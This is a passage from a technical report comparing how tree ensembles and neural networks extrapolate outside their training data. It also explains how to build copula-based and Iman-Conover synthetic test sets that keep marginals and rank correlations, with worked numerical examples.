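The same flatness can protect a tree from bad data. Suppose a linear model has learned the score 3·x1 − 0.1·x2 and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. At x1 = 1, x2 = 5 the score is 2.5. If someone records x2 as 50 by mistake, the score falls to −2 and the prediction flips. A tree ensemble that fitted the same score on values of x2 up to 10 treats 50 as about 10 and keeps a score near 2. But if 50 is a true reading and the linear rule still holds there, the linear model is right and the tree is wrong. The training data cannot show which of these is the case. (Clipping x2 at 10 before scoring would make the linear model behave like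 the tree.)

In simulations, flat extrapolation usually does badly. *Progression* (2024) trained four regression methods on 1,000 samples and tested them on inputs well beyond the training range. The ordinary random forest did worst under every shift. A forest that fits straight lines locally did much better, but it still predicted poorly where the true function was quadratic or cubic. All the test inputs were genuine, so the simulations did not measure whether flat extrapolation helps when an input is corrupted.

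An ordinary tree's output also doesn't show when the tree is extrapolating. A leaf in which 99% of training rows were positive outputs 99% even for a case far outside the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes trees whose predictions move back towards a prior average and become more uncertain as inputs get further from the training data.

### Neural networks far from the data

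Much of the theory concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes one linear formula, f(x) = Wx + b, in each. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each class's score changes at a constant rate.

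Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this does to confidence. With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the difference between the two scores. If g keeps growing with distance, confidence approaches 1. In an invented case where g is half the distance from the origin, confidence is 92% at a distance of 5, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20.

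Hein and colleagues proved that a network's confidence approaches 1 as an input grows without limit in almost every direction, as long as no region's formula gives two classes identical weights. They think a normally trained network will almost always meet this condition. The proof does not directly cover images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

However, Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability dominates the others far from the data.

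Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss becomes nearly linear far from the origin. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

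A network can extrapolate poorly even when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that the same idealised network, given enough data, learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when the data covered only some directions. Features that run from 0 to 10 do not meet this condition, because they have no negative values. In the x2 > x1 example, subtracting 5 from both features would meet it, but the theorem applies to a network trained to output the number x2 − x1, not to one trained on yes-or-no labels.

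Networks with other activation functions have different limits. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function, as when a tanh network learned tanh. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They found that the network diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other.

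Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Accurate classification does not require this, because a classifier can compute the wrong score and still assign the right class, as long as the score is on the correct side of the threshold.

### Reversion to a constant

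In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report what looks like the opposite of Hein and colleagues' result. As images and texts became less like the training data, network outputs tended to move towards one constant prediction. The constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for an ordinary classifier is the proportion of each class in the training data.

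To measure the shift, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to tell the training data from the new data. They compared how well it did with the distance between the network's outputs and the constant. The easier the new data was to tell from the training data, the closer the outputs were to the constant. This held across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The test on Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest because the team kept only the shifted examples that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident on their mistakes, so this selection may have produced part of the trend.

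Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds. These constants tend to combine into the no-input prediction. However, the signal became stronger for handwritten digits that the team had altered to fool the network, and predictions moved further from the no-input prediction.

Kang and colleagues saw the same thing when they added random specks to photographs of faces, although blurring the photographs moved predictions towards the constant as usual. The network estimated age, and they suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a shortcut feature explains the exception.

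Both results can hold for the same network, because they are about different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep the pattern of an input fixed and multiply its size without limit. Kang and colleagues change the pattern, and their theory assumes inputs of length at most 1. If a ReLU network adds no constants, then

f(αx) = α · f(x) for every α > 0,

so its score is the size of the input times a response that depends only on the pattern.

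Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar pattern of size 1 produces a score difference of 5 and an unfamiliar pattern of the same size produces a difference of 0.1. The network is then 99.3% confident on the familiar input and 52% on the unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar input becomes 100 times larger, its score difference rises to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. A weak response to unfamiliar patterns delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it if input values can grow without limit.

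Tabular data can shift in both ways. New values can exceed the training range, since an income or a transaction amount has no fixed maximum, even after rescaling. Values can also combine in unfamiliar ways across columns while each one stays moderate. Kang and colleagues did not test tabular data, so it is unclear how strongly a tabular network would revert in that case.

Reverting to the constant is not always cautious. If 95% of the training cases are negative, the constant is a 95% probability of "negative", and a classifier that reverts to it misses every positive case. Kang and colleagues showed that the training objective affects whether reverting is cautious. Their networks could classify an image, for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average. Networks that predicted the reward of each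 option therefore abstained more often as the shift grew, while standard classifiers almost never abstained.

### New combinations of familiar values

An input can be unfamiliar even if each of its values is common, so a test set that keeps every marginal distribution can still contain new combinations of values. A tree still makes a prediction for these combinations, because its leaves cover the whole input space, including regions with no training rows.

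Here is an invented set of 300 loans, in which no long-standing customer has taken out a large loan.

| | New customer | Long-standing customer |
|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 100 loans, all defaulted | none |
| Small loan | 100 loans, 51 defaulted | 100 loans, all repaid |

If a tree splits by customer type first, it puts all the long-standing customers in one leaf. They all repaid in the training data, so the tree stops splitting there and predicts that such a customer will repay a large loan. If a tree splits by loan size first, it puts all the large loans in one leaf. Those all defaulted, so it predicts that the same customer will default.

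A common rule for choosing splits minimises the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaults in a leaf. Either split produces one pure leaf of 100 loans and one mixed leaf of 200. With 51 defaults among the small loans to new customers, the mixed leaf has an impurity of 0.37 if the tree splits by customer type and 0.38 if it splits by size, so the tree splits by customer type first. With 49 defaults, the two values swap and the tree splits by size first. Two fewer defaults therefore change the predicted risk in the empty cell from 0% to 100%, while the predictions for the other three cells barely change. A random forest would average many trees with different first splits, so its prediction for the empty cell would be between 0% and 100%.

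Logistic regression, which is a network without hidden layers, adds a contribution for loan size to one for customer type. Here the two nearly cancel, so the predicted risk is close to 50%. A network with hidden layers can learn other answers for the empty cell, and these loans do not show which one is correct. Xu and colleagues connect this problem with shortcuts. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the data do not meet the paper's condition for correct extrapolation.

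Between numerical values, a ReLU network joins up what it has learned with straight segments. Rocha and colleagues review how far these can stray from a curve. If a segment meets the curve at two points a distance h apart, the error between them is at most

h² · M / 8,

where M is the largest second derivative of the curve. For the function x², M is 2, so a gap of 1 between the points allows an error of 0.25 and a gap of 2 allows an error of 1. A region with few training rows can therefore have much larger errors than the average ID score suggests. A shift that moves more cases into that region increases their share of the total.

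More training data helps a network place its bends better. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with networks of 12 hidden units, the error fell from 0.399 with 5 training points to 0.052 with 150, although the number of usable bends only rose from 10 to 12. With many features, filling the gaps takes far more linear pieces. The number needed to keep the error below ε grows like ε^(−d/2) for d features, so with ten features, reducing the error to a quarter takes about 1,000 times as many pieces.

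### Learning differences and ratios

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the rule "x2 exceeds x1", neither feature determines the class alone. Each split in a tree uses one feature, so the tree can only approximate the rule's diagonal boundary with a staircase.

If the correct class depends on whether x2 exceeds x1, and both features range from 0 to 10, a tree can approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase by cutting x1 into k equal strips and giving each strip the best single threshold on x2. When cases are spread evenly over the square, the staircase misclassifies a share 1/(4k) of them, which is 2.5% with ten strips. If the population then shifts so that x2 is always within 0.5 of x1, the error rate rises to about 25%, because every misclassified region lies within that band. Both features stay within their training ranges and the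 correct rule has not changed, but far more cases now lie where the staircase is wrong. A tree that received x2 − x1 as an extra feature could represent the rule with a single split.

Ratios raise the same problem. If a lender's training data contain debts and incomes, and prices later double, both columns may leave their training ranges while their ratio stays the same. A tree trained on the ratio can classify the new inputs as before, but a tree that approximates the ratio by splitting on the two columns will handle them as if they were the largest debts and incomes in its training data.

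Pinchuk (2026), in *Intra-tree Column Subsampling Hinders XGBoost Learning of Ratio-like Interactions*, tested how well XGBoost builds ratios for itself. In his main artificial dataset, two features a and b follow

log a = U + V + noise, log b = U − V + noise.

The label depends on V, while U is a strong nuisance variable. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels U and leaves 2V plus noise. The data also had 120 distracting columns related to U. Pinchuk measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 0.05 because 5% of cases were positive. XGBoost scored 0.168 with the raw columns alone and 0.238 with the log ratio added.

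He then changed two settings that hide a random selection of columns while each tree grows, which can speed up training and reduce overfitting. With each setting at 40%, the score on the raw columns fell by 0.090, or 54%, but with the ratio included, it fell by less than 0.01. Milder settings of 80% lowered the score on the raw columns by 0.010.

The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. In a second dataset, based on two counts with a shared level of exposure, supplying the ratio hardly helped (0.197 against 0.195), and only the strongest combination of settings clearly lowered the score, by 3.4%. The results also do not consistently support Pinchuk's explanation that hidden columns stop trees from using a and b on the same path. At the mild settings in the main dataset, the score fell but joint use of a and b did not, and in the second dataset joint use sometimes fell sharply with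 no loss of performance.

Pinchuk's results show that XGBoost can fail to fully capture a ratio even when the raw columns contain the information needed to compute it. He did not test distribution shift, so his results don't measure how much this hurts performance when the population changes.

### Comparing the two families

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), an earlier study by the TableShift team, is the largest comparison in this report for shifts in the mix of groups. The team trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by two attributes, such as race and sex, and measured accuracy in the worst-scoring group. Changing only the mix of these four groups could lower overall accuracy to that level but no further.

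At their highest overall accuracy, the tree ensembles matched or beat every other kind of model on worst-group accuracy, allowing for sampling error. The other models included ordinary neural networks, fairness methods, and networks trained by distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on an unfavourable reweighting of the training data. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the robust networks, both overall and on the worst group. It also needed much less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

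Gardner and colleagues could not identify why tree ensembles did well on worst-group accuracy. They think the most likely explanation is that trees are more accurate on tabular data in general, since overall and worst-group accuracy were strongly correlated. The robust training methods all used multilayer perceptrons because they needed a model that gradient descent can train, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the model family. It also only covers groups present in the training data, so it does not test extrapolation.

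Trees have a smaller advantage in ordinary in-distribution tests. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale et al., 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets. On the 98 datasets that nearly all the algorithms could process, CatBoost had the best average rank, at 5.5, followed by the foundation model TabPFN at 5.9 and XGBoost at 6.9. The best conventional network averaged 7.7. Almost every algorithm came first on some dataset and last on another. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost or a ResNet network made more difference than choosing between trees and networks.

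McElfresh and colleagues also found that boosted trees did much better than networks on skewed or heavy-tailed features. One plausible reason is that a tree depends almost entirely on the order of a feature's values, whereas an extreme value can dominate a network's weighted sums. Relying on order may also help trees when a shift introduces extreme or corrupted values, but the researchers used ordinary test data and did not check this.

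Neither family is more robust overall. Boosted trees are a sensible default for tabular data because no method in TableShift consistently beat them out of distribution, though much of that advantage may come from higher accuracy in general. They are a poor choice when an important trend continues beyond the training range, unless someone supplies a feature, such as a ratio or a difference, that stays within its training range. A network can follow the trend if the trend is close to linear, but it may also make an extreme prediction when a recording error produces an extreme input.

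## How is a test set built that keeps marginals and rank correlations?

Tree ensembles and neural networks can both misclassify new combinations of familiar values, and a test set that preserves rank correlations is one way to produce such combinations. One established algorithm builds the test set by reordering the values within each real column. Another draws new rows from a Gaussian copula model.

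### Copulas

If we replace every value in a table of continuous features with its position in its column, meaning the share of the column at or below it, each column is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its original shape. The remaining information is how high and low positions occur together across columns. The copula is the joint distribution of those positions. Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026), in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, define a copula as a cumulative distribution function with uniform marginals. For two features, C(u, v) is the probability that the first is in the lowest share u of its values and the second is in the lowest share v.

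Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula that connects them:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)),

where F_j(x) is the probability that feature j is at most x. It also works in the other direction: any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. A test designer can therefore change one part and leave the other alone. When the features are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. When columns contain ties, several do, and this causes trouble later.

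For example, if two features are independent, C(u, v) = uv, so both are below their medians 25% of the time. If they always rise together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, so both are below their medians 50% of the time.

For continuous features, Spearman's correlation depends only on the copula, because it uses only ranks. But it is a single number, so many copulas share the same value. The two invented files of ages and incomes had identical marginals and ρ = 0.8, but paired the ranks differently. A rank-preserving test set likewise has a different copula from the original data but the same marginals and rank correlations.

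### Reordering the real columns

*Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (Iman and Conover, 1980) introduced the reordering algorithm to generate realistic inputs for a model of an underground nuclear waste depository. Some inputs were related, such as the properties of the rock and the time until groundwater reaches the waste. The algorithm creates correlation by keeping every number in its column and changing only which numbers share a row. Mixing columns in weighted sums also creates correlation, but it distorts the marginals of columns that are not normally distributed.

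Iman and Conover (1982), *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables*, is the usual reference for the Iman-Conover method. Its examples use normal scores, which are evenly spaced percentiles of the normal distribution. The steps below follow *The Iman-Conover Method*, a page in aggregate's software documentation. The inputs are a table of n rows of real data and a target correlation matrix R. For a test set that keeps the rank correlations, R comes from the real data.

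1. Compute the scores Φ⁻¹(i/(n + 1)) for i = 1 to n, and rescale them to a standard deviation of 1.
2. Copy the scores into one column per feature and shuffle each column separately. Call the result M.
3. Compute the correlation matrix E of M. It is close to zero off the diagonal, but shuffling leaves some accidental correlation.
4. Find the Cholesky factors of E and R. These are triangular matrices L and K for which L′L = E and K′K = R, where the prime means swapping rows and columns.
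5. Compute T = M L⁻¹ K. Multiplying by L⁻¹ removes the accidental correlations, and multiplying by K introduces the target ones.
6. Reorder each real column so that its ranks match those of the corresponding column of T.

The correlation matrix of T is exactly R, because

T′T / n = K′(L′)⁻¹ E L⁻¹ K = K′K = R.

This example applies the whole procedure to A = (2, 5, 7, 8, 20) and B = (1, 3, 4, 9, 10), with a target correlation of 0.8. For two columns, K replaces the second column of scores with 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, where 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²). The shuffled scores happen to be uncorrelated here, so L changes nothing.

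| First scores | Shuffled scores | 0.8 × first + 0.6 × shuffled | Rank | A | Reordered B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.44 | 0.64 | −0.77 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.64 | −1.44 | −1.38 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.38 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.44 | −0.64 | 0.77 | 4 | 20 | 9 |

B becomes (3, 1, 4, 10, 9), which has the same five values as before. The squared rank differences sum to 4, as they did for ages and incomes, so ρ is again 0.8. The Pearson correlation is 0.67, because it depends on the values as well as their order.

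The rank correlations do not always match the target exactly. The Pearson correlations between the columns of T equal the target, but for normal scores Spearman's correlation is usually slightly closer to zero than Pearson's. In the 20-row example in the aggregate documentation, the rank correlations are 0.79 for a target of 0.80 and 0.39 for a target of 0.40, although the documentation says they match the target exactly.

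A larger table reduces the random part of the error. In the 1980 simulations, which used ranks instead of normal scores, a target correlation of 0.75 produced an average of 0.724 with 15 rows and 0.743 with 100 rows. The standard deviation across runs fell from 0.062 to 0.009. For the waste model, with 15 inputs and 100 rows, the largest difference between target and achieved correlations among the 105 pairs was 0.036. Iman and Conover note that a user can get a closer match by repeating the shuffle several times and keeping the best result.

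### Sampling from a Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula is the dependence pattern of a multivariate normal distribution, with the normal marginals removed. To generate rows from it:

1. Compute Spearman's ρ for each pair of real columns, and convert it to r = 2 sin(πρ/6).
2. Draw normal variables that have correlations r. The usual way is to draw independent ones and multiply them by a Cholesky factor of the matrix of r values.
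3. Apply the normal distribution function Φ to each variable, which gives a position between 0 and 1.
4. Replace each position by the value at that position in the real column. This is the inverse empirical distribution.

The first step is necessary because two normal variables with Pearson correlation r have a Spearman correlation ρ of (6/π) arcsin(r/2). The step inverts this formula to find the r that gives the desired ρ. For example, a ρ of 0.5 requires an r of about 0.518. The two correlations never differ by more than 0.02. The same conversion also removes most of the bias in the reordering method.

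Suppose the two independent draws for one synthetic row are 1.0 and −0.5, and r = 0.518. The first variable is 1.0 and the second is 0.518 × 1.0 − 0.856 × 0.5 = 0.09. Φ turns these into positions 0.84 and 0.54. If the 84th percentile of age in the real file is 61 and the 54th percentile of income is 32,000, the synthetic customer is 61 years old and earns 32,000.

In *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) use a similar generator but skip the conversion. They transform the real columns to normal scores and compute r directly from those. The two methods agree if the real data follow a Gaussian copula. Otherwise, the synthetic table's rank correlations can differ from the real ones, so the conversion is better when the goal is to keep Spearman's ρ.

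Reordering uses each real value once, so the marginals match exactly, but the synthetic set must have the same number of rows as the real one (or a multiple, if the user first duplicates the columns). Copula sampling can produce any number of rows, but its marginals match only up to sampling error. With 1,000 synthetic rows, a value that makes up 10% of a real column will usually make up between 9% and 11% of the synthetic one.

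With either method, the marginals and correlations don't fully determine the joint distribution, so the choice of scores or copula determines the rest. Normal scores produce roughly the pattern of a Gaussian copula. The aggregate documentation shows three sets of 1,000 pairs, made from normal, exponential and uniform scores, with identical marginals and a correlation of about 0.64. The normal scores give a smooth elliptical cloud, while the other two give shapes that look unnatural but fit the marginals and correlation equally well. A rank-preserving test set is therefore only one of many possible sets, and a careful user would repeat the test with a second set of scores or a second copula.

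### Ties, categories and missing values

Both algorithms assume that every value in a column has its own rank. SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021) describes the reordering method as designed for continuous variables. Real tables contain many counts, yes-or-no answers and rounded amounts, in which values repeat.

A common solution is to break ties at random. Chaibub Neto (2026) does this in *Using Maximal Information Auxiliary Variables to Improve Synthetic Data Generation* when he reorders columns of random noise to match the ranks of real columns. Diaz Ramos and colleagues do the equivalent for positions. If 70% of customers have no late payments and 20% have one, a customer with none gets a random position between 0 and 0.7, and a customer with one gets a random position between 0.7 and 0.9. The inverse step turns every position below 0.7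 back into zero late payments, which preserves the marginal.

Breaking ties at random may not preserve the rank correlation. Suppose two yes-or-no columns are each half "yes" and always agree. After random tie-breaking, their normal scores have a correlation of only 2/π, or 0.64, because the random positions within each half are unrelated. A Gaussian copula with r = 0.64 then produces rows in which the two columns agree only 72% of the time, so their rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.44. To correct this, the user can generate a trial table, measure its rank correlations with ties included, and adjust r until they match the real ones. The manual for *cornode*, an R function that implements the reordering method, also advises checking the final correlations, since the target is not always reachable.

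Diaz Ramos and colleagues give each category an interval as wide as its share of the data, which requires putting the categories in some order even when they have no natural one. The rank correlation then depends on the order chosen. For example, if incomes are high in the east and low in the north and south, placing the east between the other two could give a correlation near zero, and the synthetic table would lose the link between region and income. Placing the east last would keep part of that link. When a categorical variable matters this much, it is safer to generate the rows for each category separately, if each has enough rows.

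The same generator can also model missing values. If 15% of a column's values are missing, it uses positions up to 0.85 for observed numbers and the rest for "missing". It can then reproduce a tendency for older patients, for example, to have more missing test results, but not a link between missingness and something the table doesn't record.

### Impossible correlation matrices

A table of correlations can be impossible even if each entry looks plausible. If features 1 and 2 have a Pearson correlation of 0.9, and so do features 2 and 3, then the correlation between features 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62. A matrix that violates such a limit has a negative eigenvalue and therefore no Cholesky factor.

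A correlation matrix can be invalid if an analyst computes each pair's correlation from different rows because of missing values, changes individual entries by hand, or adds noise for privacy. Converting ρ to r can also make a matrix invalid. Three features can have pairwise rank correlations of −0.5, but the conversion changes these to −0.518, and three variables cannot all have pairwise Pearson correlations below −0.5.

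Diaz Ramos and colleagues repair the matrix by replacing every negative eigenvalue with a tiny positive one, rebuilding the matrix and rescaling its diagonal to 1. The repair is harmless when the matrix is only slightly invalid, but it can change a badly invalid matrix a great deal. For example, it changes correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 among three features to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A test set built from that repaired matrix would not preserve the original correlations, so the user should compare the matrices before and after the repair.

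### One generator or one per class

The simplest way to include the label is to treat it as another column. Chaibub Neto does this because his aim is to copy a whole table. The alternative is class-conditional generation, in which the user fits the marginals and correlations of each class separately, generates rows for each class, and labels them accordingly.

These methods can produce very different test sets. Suppose an illness is common at unusually low and high body temperatures but rare in between. The rank correlation between temperature and illness may then be zero, in which case a pooled generator with the label as a column would assign the illness without regard to temperature. A class-conditional generator would preserve the separate temperature distributions of ill and healthy patients, including the two peaks for the ill.

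Class-conditional generation keeps more of the information a classifier uses, because it preserves each feature's distribution within each class. It also preserves the overall marginals if the class proportions stay the same, although the rank correlations of the whole table match only approximately. However, each fit uses fewer rows. If 5% of 2,000 rows are positive, the positive class has 100 rows, and an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1. With 30 features, each class requires estimates of 435 correlations.

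Neither method guarantees that a label is still correct for the new combination of values in its row.

### Three kinds of synthetic shift

Separating marginals from dependence allows three kinds of test, each suited to a different question. The table applies each test to the columns from the worked example, A = (2, 5, 7, 8, 20) and B = (3, 1, 4, 10, 9).

| Test set | What it keeps | What it changes | Example |
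|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-preserving | Marginals and rank correlations | Other dependence | B becomes (3, 1, 9, 4, 10), and ρ is still 0.8 |
| Moved marginals | Copula | One or more marginals | A becomes (4, 10, 14, 16, 40), and every rank stays the same |
| Altered correlations | Marginals | Rank correlations | B becomes (9, 10, 4, 1, 3), and ρ falls to −0.8 |

Even the rank-preserving change affects linear statistics. The least-squares slope of B on A rises from 0.38 to 0.42, although the marginals and ρ stay the same.

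A user can shift the marginals without a copula model by applying an increasing function to a real column, such as doubling its values. This keeps the real copula unchanged, including the parts that a Gaussian copula would lose. To generate new rows instead, Faul and colleagues sample positions from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8, then convert one feature to a normal distribution and the other to a gamma distribution. Such a test can push values past a tree's last threshold, but a rank-preserving test set cannot because it stays within the observed range.

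Van Breugel and colleagues also shift a marginal in their synthetic test sets, but they generate the other columns to match the new values. If incomes rise by 20% because of inflation, each customer keeps the same debts and income rank, so the copula stays the same. If they rise because the lender has started to attract richer customers, a customer who earns 50,000 should have the debts typical of that income, so the debts change too. The new income distribution could be identical in both cases, but the test sets would differ.

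Altering the correlations is the harshest of the three for a model that relies on a link between two features. Riasat (2026), in *Dependence Fidelity and Downstream Inference Stability in Generative Models*, gives the simplest example. Two pairs of standard normal variables have identical marginals, but the correlation is ρ in one pair and −ρ in the other. The regression slope of the second variable on the first changes from ρ to −ρ, so a correlation of 0.6 turns a slope of 0.6 into −0.6. No check on single columns would notice. Riasat also proves that, if the variances stay the same, the slope can change by at most

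‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖ / (√2 · σ²),

where ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two covariance matrices, and σ² is the variance of the predictor. Keeping the covariances close therefore keeps linear regression close. The bound doesn't cover the thresholds and interactions that a tree ensemble or a neural network can learn.

### What a rank-preserving test set can lose

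Pairwise correlations do not capture interactions among three features. Suppose three independent features are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and a case belongs to the positive class when the product of their signs is positive. Within either class, each feature is still positive half the time and every pair of features is independent. Class-conditional generation would therefore give both classes the same distribution, so the features would not predict the class in the synthetic data, although they determine it in the real data.

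A Gaussian copula can also lose relations that change direction. In the earlier example of age and accidents, it would make the two nearly independent if ρ is close to zero. Class-conditional generation preserves such a relation when one of the two columns is the label, but not when both are features.

Joint extremes can also disappear. Riasat compares a Gaussian copula with a t copula, the dependence pattern of the heavier-tailed multivariate t distribution. Both have standard normal marginals and the same correlation parameter, but in simulations of 100,000 rows, the t copula gave substantially higher probabilities of both features being extreme at once. With a parameter of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the chance that the second feature is extreme when the first is extreme approaches about 25% as the threshold rises, compared with zero for the Gaussian copula. The same parameter gives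 slightly different Spearman correlations in the two copulas, so a strict rank-preserving comparison would need a small adjustment. A test set built from financial loss data with a Gaussian copula could contain too few cases in which several losses are extreme at once.

Synthetic rows can also break rules that every real row obeys, such as that a patient cannot leave hospital before arriving. Suppose admission dates are normally distributed over many months and lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five days. A Gaussian copula on the admission and discharge dates makes the length of stay approximately normal with a mean and standard deviation of five days, so about 16% of the synthetic patients leave before they arrive. Deleting those rows would change the marginals and correlations. The problem can be avoided by generating the admission date and length of stay,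 then adding them to get the discharge date.

More flexible copulas preserve some of this structure. Faul and colleagues favour a Gaussian mixture copula, which combines several normal components and can reproduce separate clusters that a single Gaussian copula would merge. They also test vine copulas, which build the joint distribution from two-feature copulas, some of them conditional on other features. A more flexible copula also changes the real data less, so the test set is less demanding for a classifier.

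Diaz Ramos and colleagues tested how well a Gaussian copula reproduces real data on five public datasets. Their synthetic tables scored 0.985 out of 1 for matching single columns and 0.939 for matching pairs of columns, but a classifier could still tell real rows from synthetic ones with an average AUC of 0.80. XGBoost trained on the synthetic rows and tested on real ones had an average accuracy of 73.9%, a reported drop of 17% relative to training on real data. The most accurate of the four other generators, a neural network, had a reported drop of 8.7%. The researchers suggest that the neural network captured nonlinear interactions that their generator missed.

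These results overstate the loss caused by the copula alone, because the generator also adds noise to protect privacy. The reported drops are approximate, because a classifier trained on real data should have the same average accuracy whichever generator it is compared with, but the published averages are hard to reconcile with a single value.

### Marginals against means and variances

Some generators match only the mean and variance of each column and the covariances between columns, which is much weaker than matching the marginals. Suppose 90% of customers spend nothing and 10% spend 100, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 37% of customers negative spending and almost none exactly zero. A classifier that fails on such data may be reacting to impossible values instead of to a change in dependence.

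Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, compared three generators using weekly click counts from four Open University courses with 376 to 2,049 learners. The first permuted each column independently, which kept the marginals but removed all dependence. The second drew from a multivariate normal distribution with the real means and covariances. The third was a Gaussian copula with the real marginals and the rank correlations of each learner's full record across the weeks.

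For each week, Inoue and Yasutake linked every two learners whose activity was closer than a fixed threshold and counted the separate groups that resulted. They compared real and synthetic data on the average number of groups over the 39 weeks and on how much that number varied. The copula came within 6% of the real average and within 3.5% of the real variation on all four courses. The multivariate normal was off by 28% to 143% on the average and by 14% to 38% on the variation. To compare the shapes of the weekly curves, they rescaled each synthetic curve by a single factor. The remaining error was 3% to 4% for the copula, 22% to 26% for the permuted columns and 18% to 36% for the multivariate normal.

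The multivariate normal data contained strong dependence between columns. They differed from permuted copies of themselves more clearly than the real data differed from theirs, by up to a factor of two. But the dependence did not match that of the real data, partly because the marginals did not match either. A synthetic table can therefore have more structure than its shuffled columns without resembling the real table.

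The study mainly examined a different generator, which a data-sharing platform used to make synthetic versions of Japanese school records. Over the term, the number of groups varied 2.6 to 4.9 times less in the synthetic records than in the real ones. Inoue and Yasutake trace this to the generator's input summary statistics, none of which recorded how activity differed from week to week.

The copula's success on the Open University data means that marginals and rank correlations were nearly enough to reproduce this grouping of learners. That is useful for sharing data, but it also means a rank-preserving test set would hardly disturb this structure. A classifier that relied on the structure could therefore pass the test and still fail if the structure changed in use. The comparison involved no labels or classifiers, so it does not measure how much accuracy a model would lose on any of the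 three kinds of synthetic data.

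## What does a drop in accuracy on such a test set show?

Suppose a classifier scores 95% on real test data and 72% on a rank-preserving test set. The two sets have the same marginals and rank correlations, so the 23-point drop must come from some other difference between them. That difference may be in the labels, in which case even a perfect classifier can lose accuracy.

### What matching the marginals and correlations leaves open

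Accuracy depends on the whole joint distribution of features and label. *Structured Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data* (Yang, Eaves and colleagues, 2024) orders checks on synthetic tables by how much of that distribution each one covers. A synthetic table can match the real one on the distribution of every pair of columns and still differ in the joint distribution, and matching only the correlations guarantees even less.

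A more demanding check compares the real and synthetic tables on the distribution of one column given all the others. If that column is the label, the distribution is P(Y|X), which a classifier is trained to approximate. A synthetic table can match every marginal and every rank correlation of the real one and still have a different P(Y|X).

A generator can score much higher on the easy checks than on the hard ones. Yang and colleagues tested eight generators on three datasets, and scores generally fell as the checks covered more of the joint distribution. They also gave each generator an overall quality score, using a comparison between two halves of the real data as the standard. The Gaussian copula scored 0.91 on a table of 215 students and 0.65 on a census table of 299,285 people. They suggest this is probably because the method does not aim to capture the full joint distribution.

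### Where the labels come from

Scoring a classifier on a synthetic row requires a label, and what the score measures depends on where the label came from.

Some labels follow from a known rule, such as whether a household's size and income qualify it for a benefit. If the tester applies the rule to the synthetic rows, P(Y|X) stays fixed and the test set has only covariate shift. Every error is then a real error, and a drop means the classifier does worse on the new mix of rows. But people mostly train classifiers because they don't have such a rule. Experts can sometimes label a sample of synthetic rows by hand, if the features contain enough information.

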